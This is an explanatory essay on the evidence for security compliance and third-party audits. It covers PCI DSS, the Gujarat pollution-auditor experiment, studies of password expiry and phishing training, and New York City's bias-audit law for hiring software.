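Better scanners would bring shops closer to full compliance. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined what could still go wrong in an organization that followed every rule. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security read line by line through three American standards, which cover federal tax information, the electric grid and payment cards (PCI DSS). They recorded a problem only if everyone reviewing that standard agreed on it.

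They found 148 problems. Following some rules would expose sensitive data, and others were impossible to enforce as written. Many left out steps or were vague enough that two careful readers could follow them differently. For instance, some set no clear deadline or didn't say who was responsible for a task. A rule can also stay on a checklist after the evidence for it has weakened, as happened with mandatory password changes.

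The researchers showed 49 of the problems to four specialists who worked with the standards. The specialists had some reason to defend the rules, because their livelihoods depended on the standards, but they had seen 36 of the problems in practice, thought 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected three. These proportions may not apply to the other 99 problems, because the researchers favored the riskiest ones when choosing which to show. The researchers also did not measure how often any of the problems led to a breach.

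Guidelines do less harm when people use judgment in applying them, but all four specialists had seen auditors treat the documents as line-by-line checklists. Stevens and colleagues also describe a habit of doing the required work shortly before an audit and neglecting it until the next one. One organization they worked with assigned a tenth of its workforce solely to compliance. Some of that work surely improved security, and nobody knows what those employees would otherwise have done, but assigning so many people to compliance leaves fewer for problems the standard doesn't mention.

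### Do companies stop at the standard?

Audited controls do not necessarily crowd out others. In *Above and Beyond*, a 2022 survey, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues asked 40 American security professionals in sectors such as health care, finance and government what their employers did beyond the standards. Thirty-seven said their organizations had added measures to cover risks they thought the rules left open. Only ten thought compliance alone provided adequate basic security.

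The researchers call the additions complementary measures, meaning that they fill gaps. The survey cannot show whether they are complements in the economists' sense, because nobody knows how many measures the same organizations would have added under a lighter standard or none. An organization that added two measures might otherwise have added five. The answers rule out only the most extreme form of displacement, in which passing the audit persuades everyone that the work is finished.

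The sample probably overstates how common the additions are. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and asked participants to suggest others, so conscientious security staff may have been more likely to respond. They also relied on participants' judgment of what the standards required. One government framework, for example, calls for login checks "commensurate with the risk", which leaves unclear whether a second login step is an extra measure or part of the rule.

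The reasons organizations gave for adding measures fit the theories of organizational search. They often acted after a security incident, on the advice of outside experts, to save money, or because an executive asked. Many of the measures were familiar. Common ones included a second login step, regular reviews of who had access to which accounts, and physical barriers. Others, such as searching the network for intruders who had set off no alarm, required newer skills. Participants were mostly satisfied, especially with measures that needed little human attention, but they described unproven products, neglected procedures and more information than staff could handle. Organizations that went beyond the standard therefore did not always adopt the controls that a risk analysis would have recommended.

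### When better audits reduced breaches

Audits of public companies' financial statements provide better evidence on complements. The accountants have to test the computer systems that produce the figures, since anyone who can get into those systems can alter the transactions. They might check who has access to the payroll system or how the company approves software changes. The same precautions can protect customers' personal data, although the accountants are not primarily looking for threats to it.

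Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, tested whether this happens. Companies that hire better auditors may also take more care of their data, so Liu looked for improvements in auditing that the audited companies had not chosen. One source was inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American body that inspects audit firms. The board first inspected different firms in different years, so Liu could compare the clients of newly inspected firms with the clients of firms not yet inspected. Liu also compared each company with itself over time under the same auditor, which removed the effect of companies switching to better auditors.

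After the first inspection of their auditor, companies were 0.4 percentage points less likely to suffer a data breach in a given year, a reduction of about 20 percent by Liu's calculation. The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest threshold in common use. The decline also began a year before the inspections, perhaps because companies or auditors were preparing for them, or because something else was reducing breaches.

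Liu's other test looked at what happened after a breach at one of an auditor's clients, since the auditor may learn from it what to look for and warn the others. Liu found that the auditor's clients in other states became 0.7 percentage points less likely to have a breach, a reduction of about 40 percent, but the effect took at least two years to appear. Because the test excluded clients in the same state, it is less likely that the remaining clients had heard about the breach from neighbors. The result is no longer statistically significant after allowing for changes over time within each state, although the estimated effect is larger.

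Neither test is conclusive alone, but they have different weaknesses and agree on the direction. The final version, published in *Management Science* (Liu, 2025), reaches the same conclusion. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that a familiar, audited control supported another kind of protection instead of displacing it. An earlier version, *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?* (Liu, 2020), described the auditor's work and the company's own controls as complementary because the effect was larger in companies with stronger internal controls. The 2023 draft shows the same pattern, but most of the differences between groups of companies are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

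The companies Liu studied still paid their own auditors, but in the first test a public body had begun checking the auditors' work. Checking may therefore help considerably even where the conflict of interest remains. The experiment in India went further by changing both how auditors were checked and how they were paid.

### Independent auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrialized Indian state, ordered the most polluting factories to hire outside auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The court included safeguards like those in the card industry and financial auditing. Auditors need a certificate from the regulator, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose the certificate for false reports.

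These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator did not trust the reports and gave them only a formal review.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) arranged a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called backchecks, to repeat a random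 fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but backchecks found 59 percent of plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

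The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers assigned and paid them, so it is unlikely that the new system had just attracted more honest firms. The new system did not end false reporting, since 39 percent of the particle readings its auditors reported were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

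About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The volume of wastewater did not change, so the plants had not just diluted the pollutants. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

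But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from the regulator even if they were reported honestly. When the regulator took action over pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70 percent of cases. It made those threats in fewer than 10 percent of the cases where it acted against a plant less than 50 percent over.

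This is strong evidence, because the researchers assigned the new system at random and measured pollution itself as well as checking the audit reports. But it does not prove that central payment alone would have worked. The researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and backchecks together, and auditors might have kept a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped too. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might in time find ways to collude with the people checking them. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300.

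### Honest measurement of the right thing

An audit can fail because the auditor reports a measurement dishonestly, or because the measurement has little to do with the harm. In Gujarat the main fault was dishonesty. The auditors were supposed to measure the pollution the regulator wanted to reduce, so accurate reports were immediately useful. The main fault at Texas City was the choice of measurement, since an independent auditor could have corrected every error in BP's injury rate without learning anything about the liquid rising in the tower.

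A simple formula separates the two. Let *c* be the share of breaches that come from weaknesses an audit tests for, and *h* the share of those weaknesses that the auditor finds and makes the company fix. If all weaknesses in each group are equally dangerous, the audit prevents a share of breaches equal to

c × h.

Suppose an audit tests for weaknesses behind 30 percent of breaches, and a lenient auditor enforces half of the fixes. The audit then prevents 15 percent of breaches. A perfectly honest and skilled auditor would raise that to 30 percent, but going higher would require changing the test. Independence can raise *h* but doesn't change *c*. It may not raise *h* all the way, because some auditors miss problems they would have reported.

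The card industry has problems with both *h* and *c*. Vendors lower *h* when they find an open database and certify the shop anyway, and Gujarat's system of assigned auditors and backchecks would probably help with that. It would do little about scanners that cannot detect SQL injection, which need better technology, and nothing about the weaknesses that Stevens and colleagues found in fully compliant organizations, because those limit *c*.

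Independent audits could also do harm if the test is poor. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a stricter audit would draw effort away from any control that competes with the audited one. A shop that could no longer buy an easy pass might move its only security specialist from investigating alarms to clearing minor items on the scan report. None of these studies measured such a shift, but the possibility is a reason to decide what an audit should test before making it stricter. This applies equally to proposed audits of frontier AI developers.

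### Version 4 of the card standard

The Council published version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022 and retired version 3.2.1 two years later. Some of the new requirements became compulsory only in March 2025. One of them requires merchants to keep a list of the program code that runs on their payment pages, approve it, and check that nobody has altered it. This fills a gap that Rahaman and colleagues had found on most live shops. Shortly before the deadline, the Council dropped this requirement from the shortest questionnaire, which is for merchants that leave all card processing to other companies. Those merchants instead confirm that their site is not open to attacks through such code, so the bank again relies on their word.

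Version 4 also introduced the "customized approach." For most requirements, the standard now gives an objective alongside the prescribed method, and a company may meet the objective in its own way. Earlier versions allowed substitutes mainly when a technical or business constraint kept a company from following the rule. A company could now propose, for example, to replace a periodic review of employees' access with software that removes access as soon as someone changes jobs. It would have to document the control, analyze the risk and show that the control works. The assessor would then design tests for the control and decide whether it met the objective.

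This lets a company adopt a needed control that isn't on the checklist and still pass the audit. It should help most where a rule is out of date or a company faces unusual risks. But it also makes the assessor's honesty and skill more important. Assessors can check a prescribed rule against a fixed procedure, but they have to use judgment to evaluate a custom control, and the company being assessed still chooses and pays them. The Council does bar assessors from evaluating controls they helped design. Repeating a random sample of the assessments, as in Gujarat, would show whether the assessors' judgments are reliable.

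Small merchants gain little from the change, because companies that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use the customized approach. They must still follow the prescribed rules, and no one outside the company checks their compliance with most of them.

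## Password expiry and phishing training: controls that outlasted their evidence

Until 2024, the payment-card standard required people who worked on card systems to change their passwords at least every 90 days. Many other organizations had a similar rule, known as password expiry. The US government's standards body now forbids the practice in its guidelines. Phishing training is newer but about as familiar. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and many employers send their staff harmless imitations to teach those who click. Researchers have studied both controls with real users, and both protect less than their popularity suggests.

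### Predicting the next password

Password expiry is meant to cut off a thief who has learned a password, but it works only if the thief cannot guess the new one. The practice goes back at least to a 1985 Defense Department guideline, yet Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, knew of no earlier attempt to measure whether expiry kept thieves out.

Researchers obtained records of 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. The records held only hashes, scrambled versions of passwords that a computer can easily produce but cannot easily reverse. They recovered passwords by hashing huge numbers of guesses and looking for matches. For 7,752 accounts, they recovered at least one password that the user had later replaced.

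The researchers then tried to work out a later password from an old one. Their program made the kinds of small edits that people make, such as raising a digit by one, doubling an exclamation mark or moving the numbers to the front. It had 534 possible edits and could apply up to three in a row. The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to find which edits worked most often, so that the program could try those first, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The most successful single edit changed a 1 to a 2.

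An attacker who has stolen the new password's hash can test unlimited guesses, and under that condition the program found the new password for 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. A login page allows only a few tries before the system locks the account. Using a shortlist of the 50 best edits, the program still succeeded for 17 percent of accounts, with an average of fewer than five guesses. Users who had made such edits before were likely to do so again, and unlimited guessing worked on 63 percent of them.

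These rates are probably somewhat high for the university as a whole, because the researchers had to leave out accounts whose old passwords they could not crack, and people with strong passwords may also choose less predictable replacements. If the program had failed on every omitted account, its success rate with unlimited guesses would have been about 31 percent instead of 41.

Even at the higher figure, a password change would have stopped this attack on most accounts. Expiry therefore has some value against a thief who wants to keep reading someone's email for months. But when passwords expire every 90 days, a thief who steals one at a random moment has an average of 45 days before it expires, which is plenty of time to copy files or send a fraudulent invoice.

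### How much expiry slows down guessing

Expiry is also meant to protect against attackers who do not have the old password and are trying every possibility. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, calculated how much it helps. Suppose an attacker could try every possible password in a year, and so would be certain to find one that never changed. Now suppose the user picks a new random password at the start of each of n equal periods in that year. The attacker can search only 1/n of the possibilities in each period, so the chance of missing the password in any one period is 1 − 1/n. The chance of finding it at least once during the year is

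1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

With four passwords a year, this attacker's chance of success is 0.68. Changing passwords more often hardly helps, because the chance never falls below about 0.63, even if the user changes passwords every day.

Changing passwords has almost no benefit against a weaker attacker. If someone can search only a tenth of the possibilities in a year, the chance of success is 10 percent without changes and 9.6 percent with four passwords. Adding one random lowercase letter to the password helps far more. It multiplies the possibilities by 26, which would cut the stronger attacker's chance from certainty to about 4 percent, even if the password is never changed.

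The formula assumes that users choose each password at random, which makes expiry look more effective than it is. If someone only changes a 1 to a 2, an attacker who has found the old password can more easily guess the new one.

### From requirement to prohibition

CESG, then the British government's information security agency, advised against regular password expiry in 2015, arguing that the usual reasoning ignored the burden on users. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines saying that organizations should not require periodic changes. NIST (2025) spent almost four years on the next revision and received nearly 6,000 public comments. The final version, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), changed "should not" to "shall not", making the recommendation a requirement. Organizations must still force a change when there is evidence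 that someone has stolen a password.

NIST also banned rules that require mixed character types. It instead requires at least 15 characters when a password is an account's only protection, and systems must reject common or previously stolen passwords. Zhang and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2010 that organizations drop expiry and ask users for much stronger passwords.

Zhang and colleagues also found a hint that requiring strong passwords conflicts with requiring regular changes. The fifth of accounts with the weakest passwords had the most predictable replacements, as one would expect, but the second-weakest fifth had the least predictable ones. Replacements became easier to predict again among users with stronger passwords. The researchers suggested that people who work hard on one good password may be unwilling to invent another three months later. If so, expiry and password strength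 trade off against each other because users have limited patience for both. They considered this explanation untested.

NIST writes its guidelines for federal agencies, and other organizations can follow different rules. Version 4 of the payment-card standard still calls for a password change every 90 days if the password is an account's only protection, unless the company continuously monitors its accounts for signs of risk. A company that holds card data and has a federal contract might therefore be subject to one set of rules that forbids password expiry and another that allows it as a way to comply.

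### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed a randomized experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. In 2023, the hospital system sent eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees, each randomly assigned to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked a link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a page telling them they had fallen for a test, along with one of four kinds of training.

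Two of the groups got a page of advice to read, and two got an exercise with questions to answer. In each pair, one version was generic and the other was about the email the employee had just clicked on. The failure rates below are simple averages across the ten emails in the trial.

| Training after a click | Average failure rate | Training sessions completed | Median time on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
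| None | 13.8% | – | – |
| Generic advice | 12.2% | 33% | 7 seconds |
| Generic exercise | 11.9% | 16% | 0 seconds |
| Advice about the email | 12.0% | 24% | 10 seconds |
| Exercise about the email | 12.1% | 24% | 6 seconds |

Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is too large to be chance, but training offers little protection when one click may be enough for an attack to succeed. At these rates, if an attacker emails 20 employees who decide independently whether to click, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95 percent without training and 92 percent with it.

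The wording of the email mattered much more. A fake notice about a password reset fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. By the end of the eight rounds, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

Employees who finished an interactive exercise later had 19 percent lower odds of failing than colleagues who were offered one and did not finish it. The exercises may work when people do them, or the employees who chose to finish may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that carefulness fully explains the difference, because people who finished a page of advice did no better than those who closed it. But finishing the exercise may have been a better sign of carefulness, since it meant answering every question, while finishing the page took only a click on a button at the bottom.

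The hospital system also required an annual security course. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. Since everyone had to take the course, there was no untrained group for comparison, and this comparison could not detect a benefit that lasted for years. Such a benefit seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months of training.

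The trial measured only clicks, at one employer. It did not record whether employees would have entered their passwords, or whether training made them quicker to report suspicious messages. Quick reporting could matter a great deal, since one early report lets the security team delete the same email from everyone else's inbox. The error page may also have made some people in the control group suspicious, which would make training look less useful than it is.

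### Studies that found more, and less

Much of the earlier research was more favorable to phishing training. In laboratory studies, volunteers who practiced on fake emails became better at spotting them. Volunteers in one of those studies spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas more than three-quarters of training sessions at UC San Diego Health lasted under a minute. The laboratory results may be correct for people who pay attention but may not predict how well training works for a nurse who quickly closes the page.

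Some studies in real workplaces also reported large gains, but they tracked click rates over time without an untrained group for comparison. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report a 94 percent improvement even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues cite two studies that are harder to dismiss. In a survey of 7,089 Korean organizations, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, and a statistical analysis of 19,000 employees at one company also found a benefit. Neither study assigned training at random, so organizations or people who trained more may have differed in other ways.

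Randomized studies of phishing training have mostly been discouraging. An experiment published in 2014 found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees. Daniele Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees at another company for 15 months and reported in 2022 that trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. In a smaller study two years later, Lain's group found a slight benefit, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing the next test worked just as well, so training may help mostly by reminding employees that phishing exists.

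UC San Diego Health still relies on both technology and training to limit the risk from phishing, and its security chief, Scott Currie, told HealthTech (*Out Phishing*, 2025) that some attacks will inevitably succeed. The magazine calculated that about 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month could get past filters that worked 99.9 percent of the time. That is a fair reason to want alert employees, and also protection that still works after someone clicks.

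A hardware security key is a small device that protects an account even if a fake login page fools an employee. The login depends on a secret that stays inside the device, and the device's response is valid only for the genuine website, so the employee has nothing useful to give away. A password manager that fills in passwords only at the correct address helps in a similar way. Ho and colleagues think an organization with limited money would probably get more from these measures than from training, although security keys and password managers can be awkward to use and don't stop an employee from downloading a harmful file.

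### Controls that go with fewer breaches

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that linked security controls to real incidents, 11 of them from industry. The strongest results were for reducing the attack surface, which means switching off services and closing connections that outsiders could exploit. Installing security updates quickly came second. Neither practice is new or requires an exotic product, but administrators have to keep doing both.

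In one of the studies, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of insurance claims and notices of possible claims. For each control, the broker divided the claim rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim.

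| Control | Ratio | Companies using it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

The table gives mixed support to the idea that organizations neglect the controls they need most. The control with by far the highest ratio was also the most common, but fake phishing emails were far more common than fast updates or limits on administrator rights, which had higher ratios or addressed more direct weaknesses. A company can buy phishing tests as a service, while removing administrator rights annoys staff whenever they want to install a program.

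The ratios are also a shaky basis for a ranking. Only 4 percent of companies lacked software to enforce secure settings, and a company without something so basic probably had many other problems. The analysts considered each control separately, so a careful company's good record counts in favor of every control it uses. Fixing high-severity flaws quickly had a higher ratio than fixing critical ones quickly, even though critical flaws are worse. Differences between the companies, or chance, could explain this. For updates, companies reported their targets, which they may not have met.

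These problems help explain why phishing tests look more effective in the insurance data than in the hospital trial. In the trial, untrained employees were only about 1.14 times as likely to click as trained ones. That difference seems too small to produce a claims ratio of 1.76, unless training helps in some other way, such as faster reporting. A simpler explanation is that companies that run phishing tests also do other things well. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) ranked awareness training and phishing tests fourth among the controls it examined, but this too is a correlation. The randomized trial deserves more weight on the narrower question of whether training stops people from clicking.

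Woods and Seymour concluded that how an organization runs a control matters more than whether it has one. Their best example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. In a study of individual Microsoft accounts, it cut the risk of break-ins by 99 percent. But in Marsh McLennan's data, companies that used it for remote logins, administrators and sensitive systems had a ratio of only 1.44, and requiring it for administrators alone had no visible benefit. Attackers may have broken in through accounts that didn't require it. Large companies may also attract more skilled attackers.

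For this reason, Woods and Seymour doubt that laws requiring particular controls would do much good. A rule to fix every software flaw within a set number of days would waste effort, since attackers only ever use about 5 percent of known flaws. They prefer measures such as the US government's public list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which administrators can use to decide what to fix first. They acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied what is visible from outside a company, so controls that rank low or do not appear may simply be harder to measure.

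### Why weak controls stay in place

Password expiry and phishing training both had reasons behind them at first. When organizations first adopted expiry, cracking a password could take months, so changing it monthly seemed a sensible way to stay ahead of attackers. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) also traces password rules to the security concerns of an earlier period. Faster computers then removed much of the advantage, although the limit Chiasson and van Oorschot calculated would have applied in 1985 too. Training given after a click had encouraging laboratory results. The yearly course had the weakest support, because even the favorable studies mostly tested people with quizzes and found that the gains faded long before the next course was due.

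Written rules help keep phishing training in place. The US health department recommends yearly training and monthly phishing tests for medium and large healthcare organizations, and insurers also ask about training. A hospital that stopped training because it found the trial convincing would still have to explain its decision to both. Default settings similarly help keep password expiry in place. Windows networks make passwords expire after 42 days unless an administrator changes the setting, so a company can have an expiry policy that nobody there chose.

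Organizations can also mistake their own habits for evidence. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked colleagues why the agency was telling the public to change passwords often. They replied that it must be good advice because the agency changed its own every 60 days, according to Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*. Cranor took the question to the agency's information chiefs. One of them asked for research, and she supplied several studies, including the North Carolina one. Few organizations employ someone with both the expertise to question such a policy and the standing to get an answer.

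Fear of blame gives managers a reason to keep a control even when the evidence against it is well known. Suppose an employer with 20,000 staff requires four password changes a year, and each takes five minutes. Together the changes take more than 6,600 hours a year, but each person loses only 20 minutes, so the time appears in no one's budget. If the security chief drops the rule and a thief later uses an old password, everyone can see who made the decision and when. The chief can reasonably prefer a small, certain waste of other people's time to a small risk of being fired.

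Compliance with both controls is also easy to prove. An auditor can confirm an expiry rule by looking at one setting, and a training system can list everyone who has finished the course. The abstract of a conference talk, *How Forced Password Expiration Affects Password Choice*, calls expiry "an easy audit check box to tick off". But ease of proof cannot be the whole explanation, because an auditor could check just as easily whether employees have security keys. It protects a weak control mainly when the rules already require that control.

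NIST's change from "should not" to "shall not" may therefore matter more than another study would. A security chief can now cite a federal guideline for ending forced password changes, and may have to justify keeping them. At least one user has begun reporting forced changes as security flaws to the websites that require them, quoting the NIST clause.

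## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: auditing what has a ready formula

In November 2021, New York City's council passed the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software, and employers had to comply from July 2023. The city had no experience with hiring algorithms comparable to the decades of experience with passwords that NIST could draw on when it rewrote its password guidelines. The city borrowed its measure of bias from federal agencies, which had applied the same calculation to hiring tests since 1978.

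### Which employers the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses AI or statistical methods to score, rank or classify people seeking a job or a promotion. It covers a program that ranks résumés, for example, but not a spam filter or a spreadsheet. The law applies only when an employer uses the software to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgment. Under the city's final rule, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

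The same program can therefore fall under the law at one company and not at another. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight and gives work experience and an interview 30 percent each, so it has to comply. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't. Applicants cannot see the weights, and the city would have to investigate to learn them.

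A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software, though a notice on its jobs page is enough. Applicants may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the law does not require the employer to provide one. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, but the employer can choose the auditor, as in the card industry. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

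### The impact ratio

The auditor starts with each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the software moves forward. The impact ratio compares this with the most successful group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

If the software selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

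The calculation follows the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, such as 0.67, as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. The threshold is a rule of thumb. A ratio below it does not prove that the employer broke the law, but the employer may have to justify the procedure.

New York adopted the calculation without this second step. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer may keep using software with a ratio of 0.67 if it posts the result. The law doesn't require anyone to investigate a low ratio, though other discrimination laws still apply. One of the city's sample audits, for a program that scores "culture fit," includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 applicants.

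### What a good ratio can hide

Software that picked applicants at random would score about 1.0, because it would select roughly the same share of every group. A perfect ratio therefore doesn't show that a program can identify who can do the job. With few applicants, random selection can also fail the four-fifths test by chance. If a program gave each of 100 men and 100 women a 25 percent chance of selection, one group's selection rate would be less than four-fifths of the other's more than a third of the time.

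Some real audits came close to testing a random program. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analyzed 116 audits that employers and vendors posted by early November 2024. The city allows auditors to use artificial test data when there are too few real applicants, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough invented applicants, this produces ratios near 1.0 whatever the software does to real people. Only 16 percent of the audit reports used test data, but real data had problems too.

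Auditors may combine applicants for different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's sample calculation appears to merge data from several positions and even several employers. The invented figures below show how this can hide large differences.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.50 |
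| Office | 15 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both combined | 45 of 200 | 45 of 200 | 1.00 |

For programs that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may set a much higher cutoff. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of women's share to men's is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio is 0.33.

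Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and they calculated how far the gaps could change the results. The same method can be applied to another of the city's sample audits, in which the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates was 0.84. The sample leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the software rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51, though that is very unlikely. If the missing people instead had the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 would be Black, and rejecting all 38 would lower the ratio to 0.77.

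### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

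The 95 percent of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. Some might not use such software, or might have decided that theirs was exempt. Others might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. Some might have sent their notices by email, put the audit somewhere hard to find, or kept a bad result private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," because an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

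Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. Even at the maximum daily fine, a year of violations costs about $550,000, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A posted ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors told the same research group that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had posted an audit with low ratios and taken it down before the students began their search. The researchers asked why and got no answer.

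The later, larger collection of audits is less favorable to employers. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. A single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some for very small groups, so a fair program could easily produce a low one by chance. The figure shows that some employers post unfavorable results, but not that half the programs discriminate.

### What the auditors said

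For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked in or around the new audit business. Most of the auditors liked the law's purpose but did not think it worked well. Many had trouble getting data, because the law puts duties on employers while the vendors often hold the records. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily choose records that would give "stellar results."

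The city's rules leave auditors a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that auditors or standards bodies have to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The formula is the most precise part of the audit, but its result depends heavily on these choices.

People warned the city about who the law would cover before it took effect. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it. Interviewees familiar with the law's drafting also said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition.

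### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called this enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

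No one has yet tested the state's 17 possible violations in a hearing. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline judgments, and the Comptroller found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Complaints were also an unreliable source of cases. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Applicants would also struggle to know when to complain, because there is no public record of an employer's decision that it is exempt.

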